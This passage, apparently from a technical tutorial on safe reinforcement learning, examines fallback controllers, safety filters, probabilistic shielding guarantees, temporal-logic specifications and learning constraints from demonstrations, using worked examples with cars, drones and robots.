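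The combined system reduced the largest deviation on the cornered track from 2.75 m to 0.94 m with a policy whose training had ended early. That met the safety limit but exceeded the maximum of 0.68 m predicted by simulations of the fallback. The sharp corners created situations that those simulations did not include.

The 2026 robot has two versions of its fallback, a slow one that recovers from more states and a fast one that returns to the path sooner. The module lets the policy continue if either version could recover. Jäger and colleagues also verified each version separately for different ranges of path curvature. On a gentle bend, the module can therefore use the results for that range instead of those for the sharpest bend, but it has to estimate the curvature ahead correctly.

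In simulation, the fallback took over at an average of 0.39 m from the path when only the fast version was available and 0.44 m when both versions were, which gave the policy about 12% more room. On the real robot, however, all three violations with the 0.5-second prediction occurred when both versions were available. Switching between fallback controllers can itself fail. In a final test, the module supervised a network trained to imitate a human driver. With a 0.6-second prediction, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path in three runs, with about one brief intervention per run.

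### Faults that affect both controllers

A fallback helps only if it still works when the learned policy fails. If both controllers rely on the same camera, a dirty lens can disable both. Damage to the machine can also disable both. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change the dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Worn brakes, for example, would make the car's assumed stopping distance wrong.

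Separate hardware and software reduce the risk. Nesti and colleagues also built a rover that runs its RL policy and its safety functions on two isolated virtual machines. The safety functions use only LiDAR, a laser range sensor, not the camera. They limit the rover's speed when it is close to an obstacle and stop it when it gets closer. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command followed within 100 ms.

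Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops in a narrow corridor, but this still relied on the network being unable to command more than 1 m/s. They then simulated a cyber-attack that removed this limit by doubling the network's output. The rover finished the course, with the safety functions slowing it at several points, but the zones had not been sized for commands above 1 m/s.

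Sharing information can also be useful, because a fallback with little information has to be cautious. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) examines this trade-off for perception. It starts from an earlier design in which a conventional LiDAR algorithm runs alongside a neural network. The algorithm provably detects any obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance, and stops the car if the network misses one. But it can't locate the lanes, so it also brakes for objects beside the car's path.

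Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the network's lane boundaries, although safety standards normally prohibit using unverified outputs this way. Bansal and colleagues permit it only if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other. They prohibit using outputs from earlier processing stages that feed the obstacle detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both the network and the safety layer that checks it.

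The tests of Synergistic Simplex used a driving simulator, with ten runs per condition and a network that always missed the obstacle. With the obstacle in its lane, the car crashed every time when it relied on the network alone, and stopped every time with either Synergistic Simplex or the earlier safety design. With the obstacle beside the lane, there were no crashes, but the car completed 10% of the routes with the earlier design and 70% with Synergistic Simplex. In a separate test, the safety layer reported the missed obstacle to the planner instead of only braking, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

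The weak point is the definition of independence, because two functions can share a sensor without either depending on the other, and low sun could then disable both. In the simulator test, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR inputs. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error alone causes a failure, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle causes one when nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. If both errors occur, the probability of failure is f₁ in the earlier design and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) in the new one. If f₁ is 10%, f₂ is 90% and f₃ is 50%, the probability is 10% in the earlier design and about 50% in the new one.

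Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that is true only if f₃ is small or the two errors rarely coincide. They also argue that a car with wrong lane boundaries is unsafe anyway, as it would be with broken brakes, so the original guarantee never covered this case. This argument supports the wording of the guarantee but doesn't show that the overall risk is low. The tests can't show that either, because they assumed correct lane detection and stationary obstacles.

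### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is an unusually convenient fallback for the car because a parked car uses no energy and needs no control, though it is a poor choice in a motorway lane. A drone falls if it switches off its motors, and it can hover only until the battery runs out, so the hovering states are not an invariant set once the model includes the battery. The drone's fallback therefore has to be a landing, and a state is recoverable only if the remaining charge is enough to reach a safe landing site.

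Stopping can also be unsafe in medicine. Stopping an insulin pump protects a patient from low blood sugar, but over several hours the patient's blood sugar may rise to a dangerous level. The fallback has to be an established treatment plan or a clinician, and it must remain available for as long as the patient needs it.

### Switching or filtering

A Simplex system replaces the policy's action entirely, while a safety filter changes it as little as possible. At 15 m/s on the dry road, the barrier-function filter in the earlier example starts braking at about 29 m and requires only 0.55 m/s² at 28 m. The switching rule does nothing until 14.5 m and then brakes at 8 m/s². Passengers would prefer the filter, which also keeps most of what the policy has learned.

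The case for switching is that engineers can do the difficult analysis before deployment. Jäger and colleagues, who favour switching, needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to verify one version of their fallback. After that, even the slowest decision took less than a tenth of the control period. For some machines, a filter's optimisation problem is non-convex, which makes it hard to guarantee a solution in time. Conflicting constraints may also leave the problem with no solution. Near the boundary, a filter's constraint can repeatedly start and stop affecting the action.

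A weighted average of the two controllers' commands can be worse than either command alone. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average steers straight into it. It is sounder to use a filter for small, early corrections and switch to a verified fallback when the filter finds no solution or runs out of time. The filter then preserves performance, and safety doesn't depend on the filter's optimisation succeeding at every step.

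## How the parts work together and what the joint guarantee says

A shield that has to learn how the machine moves must check a range of possible futures before each action, and its uncertainty estimate determines how wide that range is. Recovery-based shielding, the Gaussian process system from the first section, works this way. Goodall and Belardinelli presented it in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, with a proof and test results, so we can compare the proof with the results.

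### From a proposed action to a decision

One of their tests is cartpole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. The state has four variables: the cart's position, the pole's angle and the rate at which each changes. A separate Gaussian process for each variable takes the current state and action and predicts how much that variable will change in one time step. When the policy proposes an action, the shield

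1. starts from the measured state, with a small variance for sensor noise,
2. predicts the state after the proposed action, and then after each further step under the fallback, up to N steps ahead,
3. surrounds each predicted mean μ with an ellipsoid, (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ z², where Σ holds the variances of the prediction and the correlations between variables, and
4. checks that every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and that the last one also lies in the invariant set.

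If every check passes, the policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback acts. The ellipsoid's size in standard deviations, z, depends on the tolerance ε, which is the risk the designer accepts at one time step. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ requires a z of about 3.7, and 10⁻⁵ requires about 4.3.

From the second step on, each prediction starts from a state that is itself uncertain. Passing a bell curve through a nonlinear function gives a distribution that isn't a bell curve and has no simple formula. The shield therefore calculates the mean and variance of the result and treats it as a bell curve with those values, a method called moment matching. The shield can use an exact formula for this calculation if the fallback controller is linear, but would need sampling if it were a neural network.

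The ellipsoids don't have to grow at every step, because the fallback corrects errors. Suppose the fallback moves a variable a fifth of the way back to equilibrium in each step, while disturbances add a variance of 0.01. A variance of 0.04 then becomes 0.8² × 0.04 + 0.01, or about 0.036, after one step and eventually settles near 0.028. Without the fallback, the variance would rise by 0.01 at every step.

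The alternative is to simulate many random futures and count the failures. For every decision, the shield would need to simulate about 46,000 futures without a failure to confirm a risk below 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence. In a timing test on cartpole with N = 20, simulating only 5,000 futures took about 20 times as long as evaluating the formula.

The learned policy trains inside the same model. Each simulated run starts from a state that the machine has visited and lasts up to 16 steps. These runs don't use the shield, since mistakes in simulation damage nothing. If a run becomes unsafe, the program ends it and gives no further reward.

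### What the theorem promises

The theorem assumes that the invariant set lies inside the safe set, that the machine starts in the invariant set and that the fallback keeps it there. It also assumes that the Gaussian processes are calibrated and that the predicted distributions are close to Gaussian. Under these assumptions, the machine stays safe for a whole run with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the tolerances over all steps.

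The proof extends the argument for model predictive shielding, in which the fallback can always rely on the last check that passed. With an uncertain model, a passed check may be wrong. The probability that at least one of these checks is wrong during the run is at most the sum of their tolerances, whether or not the errors are independent.

This sum grows quickly. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ per decision, the risks add up to 0.36, so the theorem guarantees only a 0.64 probability of a safe hour. With 10⁻⁴, the sum reaches 1 after 10,000 decisions, or less than 17 minutes, after which the theorem guarantees nothing. The actual risk may be far lower, since most actions bring the car nowhere near its limits, but the proof counts the full tolerance for every decision.

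A guarantee of 99.9% for an hour would need a tolerance of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per decision. This would raise z only from 3.7 to 5.4, but the guarantee would rely on the bell curve being accurate for events that happen once in 36 million decisions.

Goodall and Belardinelli also give a sequence of tolerances that shrink over time so that their sum never exceeds a fixed ε. If ε is 0.02, the tolerance after an hour of driving is 1.6 × 10⁻¹² and z is about 7. The shield therefore becomes more conservative the longer the car drives, even if the road stays the same.

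### Where the proof and the experiments part

The caption of the paper's results table gives a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, which appears to be a mistake. The table lists a bound of 0.98 for six of the ten tasks, with runs of 200 steps, and 0.90 for two tasks with runs of 1,000 steps. Both bounds fit a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, while 10⁻⁵ would give 0.998 and 0.99. The appendix lists a default z of 3.82 and a per-step probability of 0.9999, which also corresponds to 10⁻⁴. The other two tasks have a listed bound of 0.99 for runs of up to 200 steps, which fits neither tolerance.

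The theorem takes the fallback and its invariant set as given. For cartpole, Goodall and Belardinelli calculated both from the equations of motion, so they had to know the dynamics to build the fallback, even though the shield learns them from data. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they estimated the invariant set by testing larger and larger ellipsoids with 256 simulated runs each. Even if all 256 runs succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1.2%, more than 100 times the tolerance.

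Calibration is harder to ensure. The theory cited in the proof multiplies each standard deviation by a factor that depends on the amount of data and on the unknown function's norm, which engineers usually can't determine. The shield uses a fixed factor of 3.82 instead. The theorem also holds only with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the models are not calibrated, and the listed bounds do not include δ.

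To check the bell-curve assumption, Goodall and Belardinelli drew 5,000 samples from the learned model at each predicted step and ran standard tests of normality. The distributions mostly passed in Cartpole, but in the tasks with obstacles they failed at about two-thirds of the steps, including every step from the twelfth on. Goodall and Belardinelli consider the deviations mostly negligible. They may be right about the bulk of the distribution, since a test with 5,000 samples detects even slight skew. But the guarantee depends on events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 5,000 samples contain an average of only 0.5 such events.

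The proof also has a gap. It assumes that each ellipsoid contains the state with probability 1 − ε and gives the whole recovery the same probability of success. But a recovery passes through up to N ellipsoids, and their risks add up too. With 20 ellipsoids and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the risk per decision could be as high as 0.2%, which over 200 decisions would lower the bound from 0.98 to 0.60. The true drop is probably much smaller, because when a recovery goes wrong, the state usually falls outside several successive ellipsoids.

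The formula for z is also meant for a single variable. With z = 3.82, an ellipsoid in four dimensions contains about 99.4% of a bell-shaped distribution, not 99.99%. This makes no difference for one flat limit, such as the end of the cart's track, but a recovery has to stay within several limits at once.

### Ten simulated tasks

Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with four other methods, using five training runs for each. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian train with a cost budget and have no shield. MPS is the model predictive shielding method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), and DMPS is its extension from *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The table gives the average return at the end of training, followed in brackets by the measured probability of staying safe for CPO and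 PPO-Lagrangian. The three shielded methods all had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on every task.

| Task | Gaussian process shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Listed bound for the Gaussian process shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cartpole | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 (1.000) | 188.0 (0.910) | 0.98 |
| cartpole2 | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) | 0.98 |
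| mountain_car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) | 0.90 |
| obstacle | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 (1.000) | 32.9 (1.000) | 0.98 |
| obstacle2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) | 0.98 |
| obstacle3 | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (0.900) | 33.4 (0.148) | 0.98 |
| obstacle4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (0.924) | 33.4 (0.000) | 0.98 |
| road | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) | 0.99 |
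| road_2d | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 (0.969) | 24.1 (0.073) | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) | 0.90 |

Goodall and Belardinelli report that their method earned the highest return among the perfectly safe methods on seven of the ten tasks. Two of those seven are ties, and on obstacle2, obstacle3 and obstacle4 its lead over DMPS is smaller than the standard error. The result is still respectable because MPS and DMPS ran in easier versions of the tasks, with no disturbances or sensor noise, since they need an exact model without randomness.

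The comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is unfair in the other direction, as Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge, because neither method had a fallback or an invariant set. PPO-Lagrangian, the most reliable method in the CRAX benchmark, violated the constraint in every episode on four of these tasks, even though its cost limit was 0.01. That result suggests poor tuning more than a flaw in the method.

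On cartpole2, safety came with a large loss of performance. The task rewards the cart for reaching a target velocity, while the fallback tries to bring it to rest at the centre. The shielded policy was always safe but earned only 30.7, compared with 171.0 for PPO-Lagrangian, which was safe 81.1% of the time. CPO earned 152.0 with a measured safety of 98.0%, which equals the bound listed for the shield. On these numbers, an engineer who could accept a 2% failure rate would prefer CPO, although its safety figure is only a measurement and would have to be checked again after any change to the policy.

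The perfect scores were measured at the end of training. The program starts with data from random actions, and the Gaussian processes are poorly calibrated until they have enough data. The shield allowed some violations during this phase. A robot that learned on real hardware would therefore be at greatest risk before the theorem applies. Collecting the first data under the fallback would reduce that risk, but the models would then have little information about states the fallback never reaches.

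If the invariant set is too small, the shield can keep the learned policy from ever acting, as happened in the Hopper task. The robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for forward speed. The verified set was tiny compared with the robot's range of movement, so the shield classified almost every state as unrecoverable and intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and earned exactly 1,000 points, so it got no bonus for hopping forward.

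### Monitoring a requirement that covers a period of time

Some requirements concern a whole period, such as "hold the right speed for the last ten seconds". Beirami and Islam, whose conformal shield for a simulated F-16 appeared in the section on uncertainty, wrote their requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how signals change over time:

always, from T − W to T: |V − V_set|/V_set ≤ τ

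V is the airspeed and V_set is its target. In normal flight, the run lasts T = 60 seconds, and the airspeed must stay within τ = 5% of the target for the last W = 10 seconds. The logic also gives each flight a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the flight meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. If the largest error in those ten seconds is 3%, the robustness is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02.

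At each step, the shield predicts airspeed six steps ahead and calculates the worst-case robustness within the conformal margin. If any throttle settings keep this value positive, the shield applies the most permissive of them. Otherwise, it applies the setting with the highest robustness. In both cases, the setting can change only by a limited amount from one step to the next.

Unlike recovery-based shielding, this design has no separate fallback controller and no invariant set, so the shield never checks whether the aircraft can recover after the six steps. Its probabilistic guarantee is also much weaker. Each one-step margin may miss the true airspeed 30% of the time. If the misses were independent, all six predictions would be correct only about 12% of the time. Without independence, adding the six risks gives an upper bound of 1.8 on the probability of at least one miss, which is uninformative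 because no probability exceeds 1.

Nevertheless, all 20 test flights with the shield met the requirement under moderate disturbances, compared with 18 for the policy alone. This may be because the shield recalculates ten times a second and so corrects its mistakes before they grow. The results don't include an intervention rate, so we can't tell how much of the flying the learned policy did.

### The car with a margin for uncertainty

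If the car decelerates at 5 m/s², the conformal lower bound, it needs 22.5 m to stop from 15 m/s. The table uses this bound in the switching rule from the previous section.

| Gap now | Gap after one more step | Margin when braking at 5 m/s² | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.0 m | 26.5 m | 4.0 m to spare | policy acts |
| 26.5 m | 25.0 m | 2.5 m to spare | policy acts |
| 25.0 m | 23.5 m | 1.0 m to spare | policy acts |
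| 23.5 m | 22.0 m | 0.5 m short | full braking |

The car must therefore brake once the gap falls below 24 m. If the road were known to be dry, the car could wait until the gap was 15.6 m, so the uncertainty adds 8.4 m to the required gap.

When the car starts braking 23.5 m from the obstacle, it stops 9.4 m short of it on the dry road and 1.0 m short if it decelerates at exactly 5 m/s². On the wet road, where the tyres provide only 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 6.1 m/s.

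The guarantee has two layers. First, if the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² and the measured gap is correct, the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the policy proposes. Second, the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² with 95% probability, provided that the road resembles those in the calibration tests. Since the surface stays the same throughout one approach, the 5% risk applies once per approach, not ten times a second. Over 20 approaches on independently chosen roads, the chance that at least one road falls below the bound is 64%. Even then, a policy that brakes earlier than the limit requires may stop in time on the wet road, but one that always drives up to the limit will crash there.

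### How overrides affect learning

An override also changes what the policy learns. In the earlier example of a barrier-function filter, the car had to brake at 0.55 m/s² or more at a gap of 28 m. Whether the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², holding its speed or braking at 0.3 m/s², the filter brakes the car at 0.55 m/s² and the reward is the same. The reward therefore doesn't indicate that braking at 0.3 m/s² was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

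Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with a filter. The training program can treat the filter as part of the environment, or as the last layer of the policy, so that the learning signal passes back through it. Aliasing does more harm in the second case because the filter directly removes part of the signal. A common remedy is to penalise the policy in proportion to the size of the correction. In the example, the three proposals need corrections of 2.55, 0.55 and 0.25 m/s², so the third, which is closest to safety, gets the smallest penalty. With suitable remedies, the second method matched or beat the first in a range of tasks.

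*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a related remedy, an extra training term that pulls the policy's proposed actions towards the filtered ones. A simpler arrangement also worked in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025). A predictive filter corrected a drifting car heavily at first, though early episodes still ended when the car strayed too far from its path. The policy needed fewer corrections as training went on, and it learned faster than without the filter.

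*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a perfect filter leads to the same final performance as the best safe policy. This is because a perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest possible invariant set. It therefore leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every unsafe policy safe.

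The theorem concerns the end of training, so aliasing can still slow the policy's progress before then. The theorem requires a filter that is as permissive as possible and never changes. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield meets neither condition, because its invariant set is a cautious approximation and its models change as they learn. On Hopper, the shield allowed no actions, so no amount of training could have helped.

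A policy that performs perfectly with a filter may still be dangerous without it. If the filter turns an unsafe proposal into a good action, the policy receives no penalty for the proposal, so training does not discourage it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it. Goodall and Belardinelli's policies were still unsafe on their own at the end of training, although they had trained without the shield in simulation.

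### Why the intervention rate matters

On Hopper, the violation rate was 0% but the intervention rate was 100%, so the fallback was in control the whole time. This result looks like one of the method's successes if only the violation rate and return are reported. The 2019 paper on model predictive shielding already set two goals, keeping the system safe and using the learned policy as often as possible, and a violation rate measures only the first.

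The two rates together also help locate a fault. If a system has many violations but few interventions, the check is missing dangers, perhaps because its error margin is too small. If it has many of both, the fallback is probably taking over too late or failing to recover. Many interventions without violations may mean the policy has learned little about safety or the invariant set is too small. Engineers can distinguish these last two causes by checking whether the fallback could have recovered from the states in which the policy lost control.

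An intervention rate counts a correction of 0.1 m/s² the same as an emergency stop, so the average size of the correction is worth reporting too. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters intervene in an all-or-nothing way, but even among those, some replace the action completely and others adjust it slightly.

A low intervention rate can also leave the fallback largely untested. If a car completes 1,000 test drives without a collision and the fallback takes over in three of them, the drives provide a lot of evidence about the policy on those roads but only three trials of the fallback.

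## Writing down what safe means

The guarantee covers only the requirement that the car never hits the obstacle. People usually want something broader, such as "do not endanger anyone", which no program can evaluate. To turn that intention into a constraint, an engineer must choose measurable quantities, thresholds, a time horizon and an acceptable risk, and each choice leaves something out.

### From an intention to a number

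No sensor measures danger, so engineers measure something else, such as the gap between a car and whatever is in front of it. This measure misses harm to a cyclist who swerves into a wall to avoid the car. Engineers then set a minimum acceptable gap. If it is 2 m, a gap of 1.9 m fails and one of 2.1 m passes, whether the car is moving at walking pace or at 15 m/s.

The rule also needs a time horizon. Suppose it covers only the next second, and the car holds 15 m/s from the 28 m mark. After one second the gap is 13 m, so the car has met the rule with 11 m to spare. But it needs 14.1 m to stop on a dry road, so it will hit the obstacle at 4.1 m/s even if it brakes fully now. The last choice is the acceptable risk, which is how often the car may break the rule.

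### Temporal logic

Engineers often write such rules in a temporal logic, as Beirami and Islam did for the F-16's airspeed. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines true-or-false statements with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express "always avoid the cells with buildings" or "wait until the crossing is clear", and a program can compute a shield from such a formula. The logic used for the F-16, signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, adds measured values and time in seconds. A rule for the car might be

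always, from 0 to 5 s: gap ≥ 2 m.

A run's robustness is the margin by which the formula holds, and *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) explains how to calculate it for any formula. The basic value is the measurement minus the threshold. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over the interval, so the robustness of the car's rule is

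ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 5 of (gap(t) − 2).

The table applies the rule to runs from earlier sections, all at 15 m/s until the car brakes.

| Run | Smallest gap | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 28.0 m, dry road | 13.9 m | 11.9 m |
| Brakes at 23.5 m, dry road | 9.4 m | 7.4 m |
| Brakes at 23.5 m, decelerates at 5 m/s² | 1.0 m | −1.0 m |
| Brakes at 28.0 m, wet road | 0 (hits at 1 m/s) | −2.0 m |
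| Brakes at 14.5 m, wet road | 0 (hits at 10.4 m/s) | −2.0 m |

The last two runs have the same robustness, although the car has about 109 times as much kinetic energy at impact in the second. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring collisions by kinetic energy. It collects 19 driving rules from earlier work, writes most of them in STL and gives each a violation score. The score for "stay on the drivable area" adds a term for the car's distance from the road to the area of the car that is off it, because that area stops growing once the whole car has left the road.

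The choice of score can change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose one car comes 1 m too close to another for one time step, and a second car comes 0.2 m too close for ten steps. The first car did worse if the score is the worst shortfall (1.0 against 0.2), but the second did worse if the score is the sum of the shortfalls (2.0 against 1.0).

A run-time check also has to give a result before the five seconds are over. After one second at constant speed from 28 m, the final robustness cannot exceed 11 m but may still fall to −2 m. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses such intervals for unfinished runs. To narrow the interval, the check has to predict the rest of the run.

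Turning a formula into a controller can lose more of the meaning. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) converts signal temporal logic (STL) rules into control barrier functions, but excludes "until", "or" and nested operators such as "eventually always". The remaining logic cannot express "stop or change lane" or "wait until the pedestrian has crossed".

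### Terms that sensors cannot establish

Chang and colleagues' formulas use the exact outlines of all vehicles and pedestrians, which a simulator can supply. On a real road, a car has only estimates of these outlines, and it has none for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

One response is to assume the worst case, that someone might step out from behind the van at any moment. The car must then always be able to stop before it reaches the van's edge. On a dry road this allows 12.6 m/s when the edge is 10 m away but only 4 m/s at 1 m, so the car would have to crawl past every parked van. A usable rule needs an assumption about how pedestrians behave, such as a maximum speed, and its guarantee depends on that assumption. Chang and colleagues, for instance, assume in their time-to-collision rule that pedestrians and cyclists stop suddenly, so the rule does not cover a pedestrian who starts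 running towards the car's path.

Some requirements are hard to express in measurable terms. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it. A camera can show a slope, but not whether the ground will give way under a wheel.

### When no action satisfies every rule

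Rules that are each sensible can conflict. Suppose the car must stay at least 2 m from an obstacle and, for comfort, must never brake harder than 3 m/s². From 15 m/s it needs 37.5 m to stop, or 39.5 m including the gap. If it is travelling at that speed 28 m from the obstacle, no braking command satisfies both rules, even on a dry road.

Chang and colleagues describe a real case in which a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo self-driving car. The car swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. It could not both avoid the rider and stay in its lane.

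A rulebook settles conflicts by ranking the rules. In the version that Chang and colleagues use, a rule with m rules ranked below it has a weight of 2ᵐ, and a run's error is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. If "no collision" ranks above three other rules, breaking it adds 8 to the error, which is more than breaking all three of the others would add. Because 19 rules have more than 10³⁵ possible rankings, Chang and colleagues sort the rules into groups, such as collision avoidance, road compliance and comfort, and rank the groups.

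For pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic scenarios, the rulebook agreed with the majority human preference 80.9% of the time, close to the rate for a typical individual judge, about 84%. Fitting the rulebook's ranking to each scenario raised agreement to 86.0%, which suggests that no single ranking suits every situation. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default ranking placed swerving away higher, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem, and none of the formulas includes responsibility.

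Small changes in wording also mattered. One rule required the car's whole outline to be on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues required only the car's centre to be there, the preferred trajectory under the rulebook changed in 69 pairs, and the rule that decided the outcome changed in 171 pairs.

Ranking rules also limits what a system can guarantee. If the controller may break a lower-ranked rule to satisfy a higher one, the lower rule is guaranteed only when the two do not conflict. A ranking doesn't help if a car can avoid one person only by hitting another.

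### Who chooses the acceptable risk

In a CMDP, the cost budget expresses how much risk is acceptable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard if the budget equals the lowest achievable cost, and soft if it is higher. The mathematics works for any budget and doesn't determine which one is right.

The unit of exposure can make the same risk look negligible or alarming. A collision probability of one in a million per approach means an average of ten collisions a day in a fleet of 100,000 cars that each make 100 approaches a day. A limit on collision probability also ignores severity unless the designer sets separate limits for, say, a bump at 1 m/s and a crash at 10 m/s.

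A higher limit often benefits some people while putting others at risk. If a car leaves a smaller margin, its passengers arrive sooner, but pedestrians face more danger and have no say in the setting. If no regulator or owner makes this choice explicitly, the engineer who sets ε makes it for everyone on the road.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

An experienced driver follows many rules that nobody has written down. Inverse constrained RL tries to infer them from recorded driving. The inputs are demonstrations that satisfy the unknown constraint, a reward function that describes what the driver was trying to achieve, and usually a simulator. The output is a cost function c(s, a), which any constrained RL method can then use. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the algorithm alternates between a policy and a constraint:

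1. Train a policy to maximise the reward under the current constraint. At first there is none.
2. Compare the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations.
3. Raise the cost of states and actions that the policy uses and the expert avoids.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

In step 3, the algorithm looks for the cost function that maximises

J_C(learned policy) − J_C(expert),

where J_C is again the expected total cost. If the shortest route crosses a field and every demonstration goes around it, the first policy crosses the field, and the algorithm infers that the field is forbidden.

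Many constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Suppose a driver travelling at 15 m/s always starts braking 40 m before an obstacle, at 2.8 m/s². She may believe that braking any later is unsafe, or she may have weak brakes, or she may dislike braking hard. If she brakes early for comfort, an algorithm whose reward function counts only travel time will mistake her preference for a safety rule. Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same data, so most methods assume that the reward is known.

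Combining both into one learned reward avoids the separation, but such a reward may not carry over to different dynamics or constraints (*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

Demonstrations also reveal little about acceptable risk. Forty runs without an accident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an accident rate of up to about 7%.

### The learned constraint depends on the machine

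Even with the correct reward and unlimited data, these methods may not recover the constraint that the expert had in mind. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the methods instead recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube, and the safety game finds the same kind of set by working backwards from the unsafe states.

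The proof starts from the fact that a safe expert never enters the tube, because every route out of it ends in failure. An expert who avoids only the failure states therefore behaves exactly like one who avoids the whole tube, and no set of safe demonstrations can tell them apart. The algorithm then trains a classifier that gives each state the cost

c(s) = log(learner's visits / expert's visits),

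where visits are relative frequencies. At the start, the learner has no constraint and explores everywhere, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The cost is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

For the car, the failure states are those with no gap left. At 15 m/s, the tube includes every gap below 14.1 m on a dry road and every gap below 28.1 m on a wet road. If the demonstrations come from wet roads, the algorithm learns a constraint that forbids driving at 15 m/s with a 20 m gap. The same constraint would forbid this on a dry road, where the car could stop with 5.9 m to spare.

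Qadri and colleagues call such a transfer to a more agile machine overly conservative, and point out that sometimes no policy can satisfy the transferred constraint. When the transfer is to a less agile machine, the result depends on how the engineer uses the constraint. A wet-road policy trained to stay out of the dry-road tube for a whole run will learn to brake earlier. But a run-time check that treats every state outside the dry-road tube as recoverable will let the car hold 15 m/s at 20 m on the wet road, and the car will crash.

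The researchers tested the theory on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. They used about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions of the car, including an agile one with about twice the control range of the other. The learned constraints resembled the tubes computed by a Hamilton-Jacobi solver. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle, which may explain why earlier researchers, who often used agile systems, thought they had recovered the failure states.

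The theorem requires the expert to visit every safe state, which real drivers never do. Safe states missing from the demonstrations may look forbidden, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors in their experiment to such gaps.

The result is also useful to anyone who stays with the same machine, because a safety filter needs the tube, which normally takes a lot of computation to find. To recover the failure states themselves, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several machines and keeping only the states that all the machines avoid, but they have not tested this.

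### Learning from safe examples alone

Many methods also need examples of unsafe behaviour, either from exploration or from recorded violations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate these examples in a learned model instead. The method slightly changes the expert's actions and predicts what would have happened. If the altered run would have earned more reward, the method assumes it broke a constraint, because an optimal expert would otherwise have chosen it. This inference is valid if the expert is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact. If an expert driver was merely slow, for example, the method marks safe driving as dangerous.

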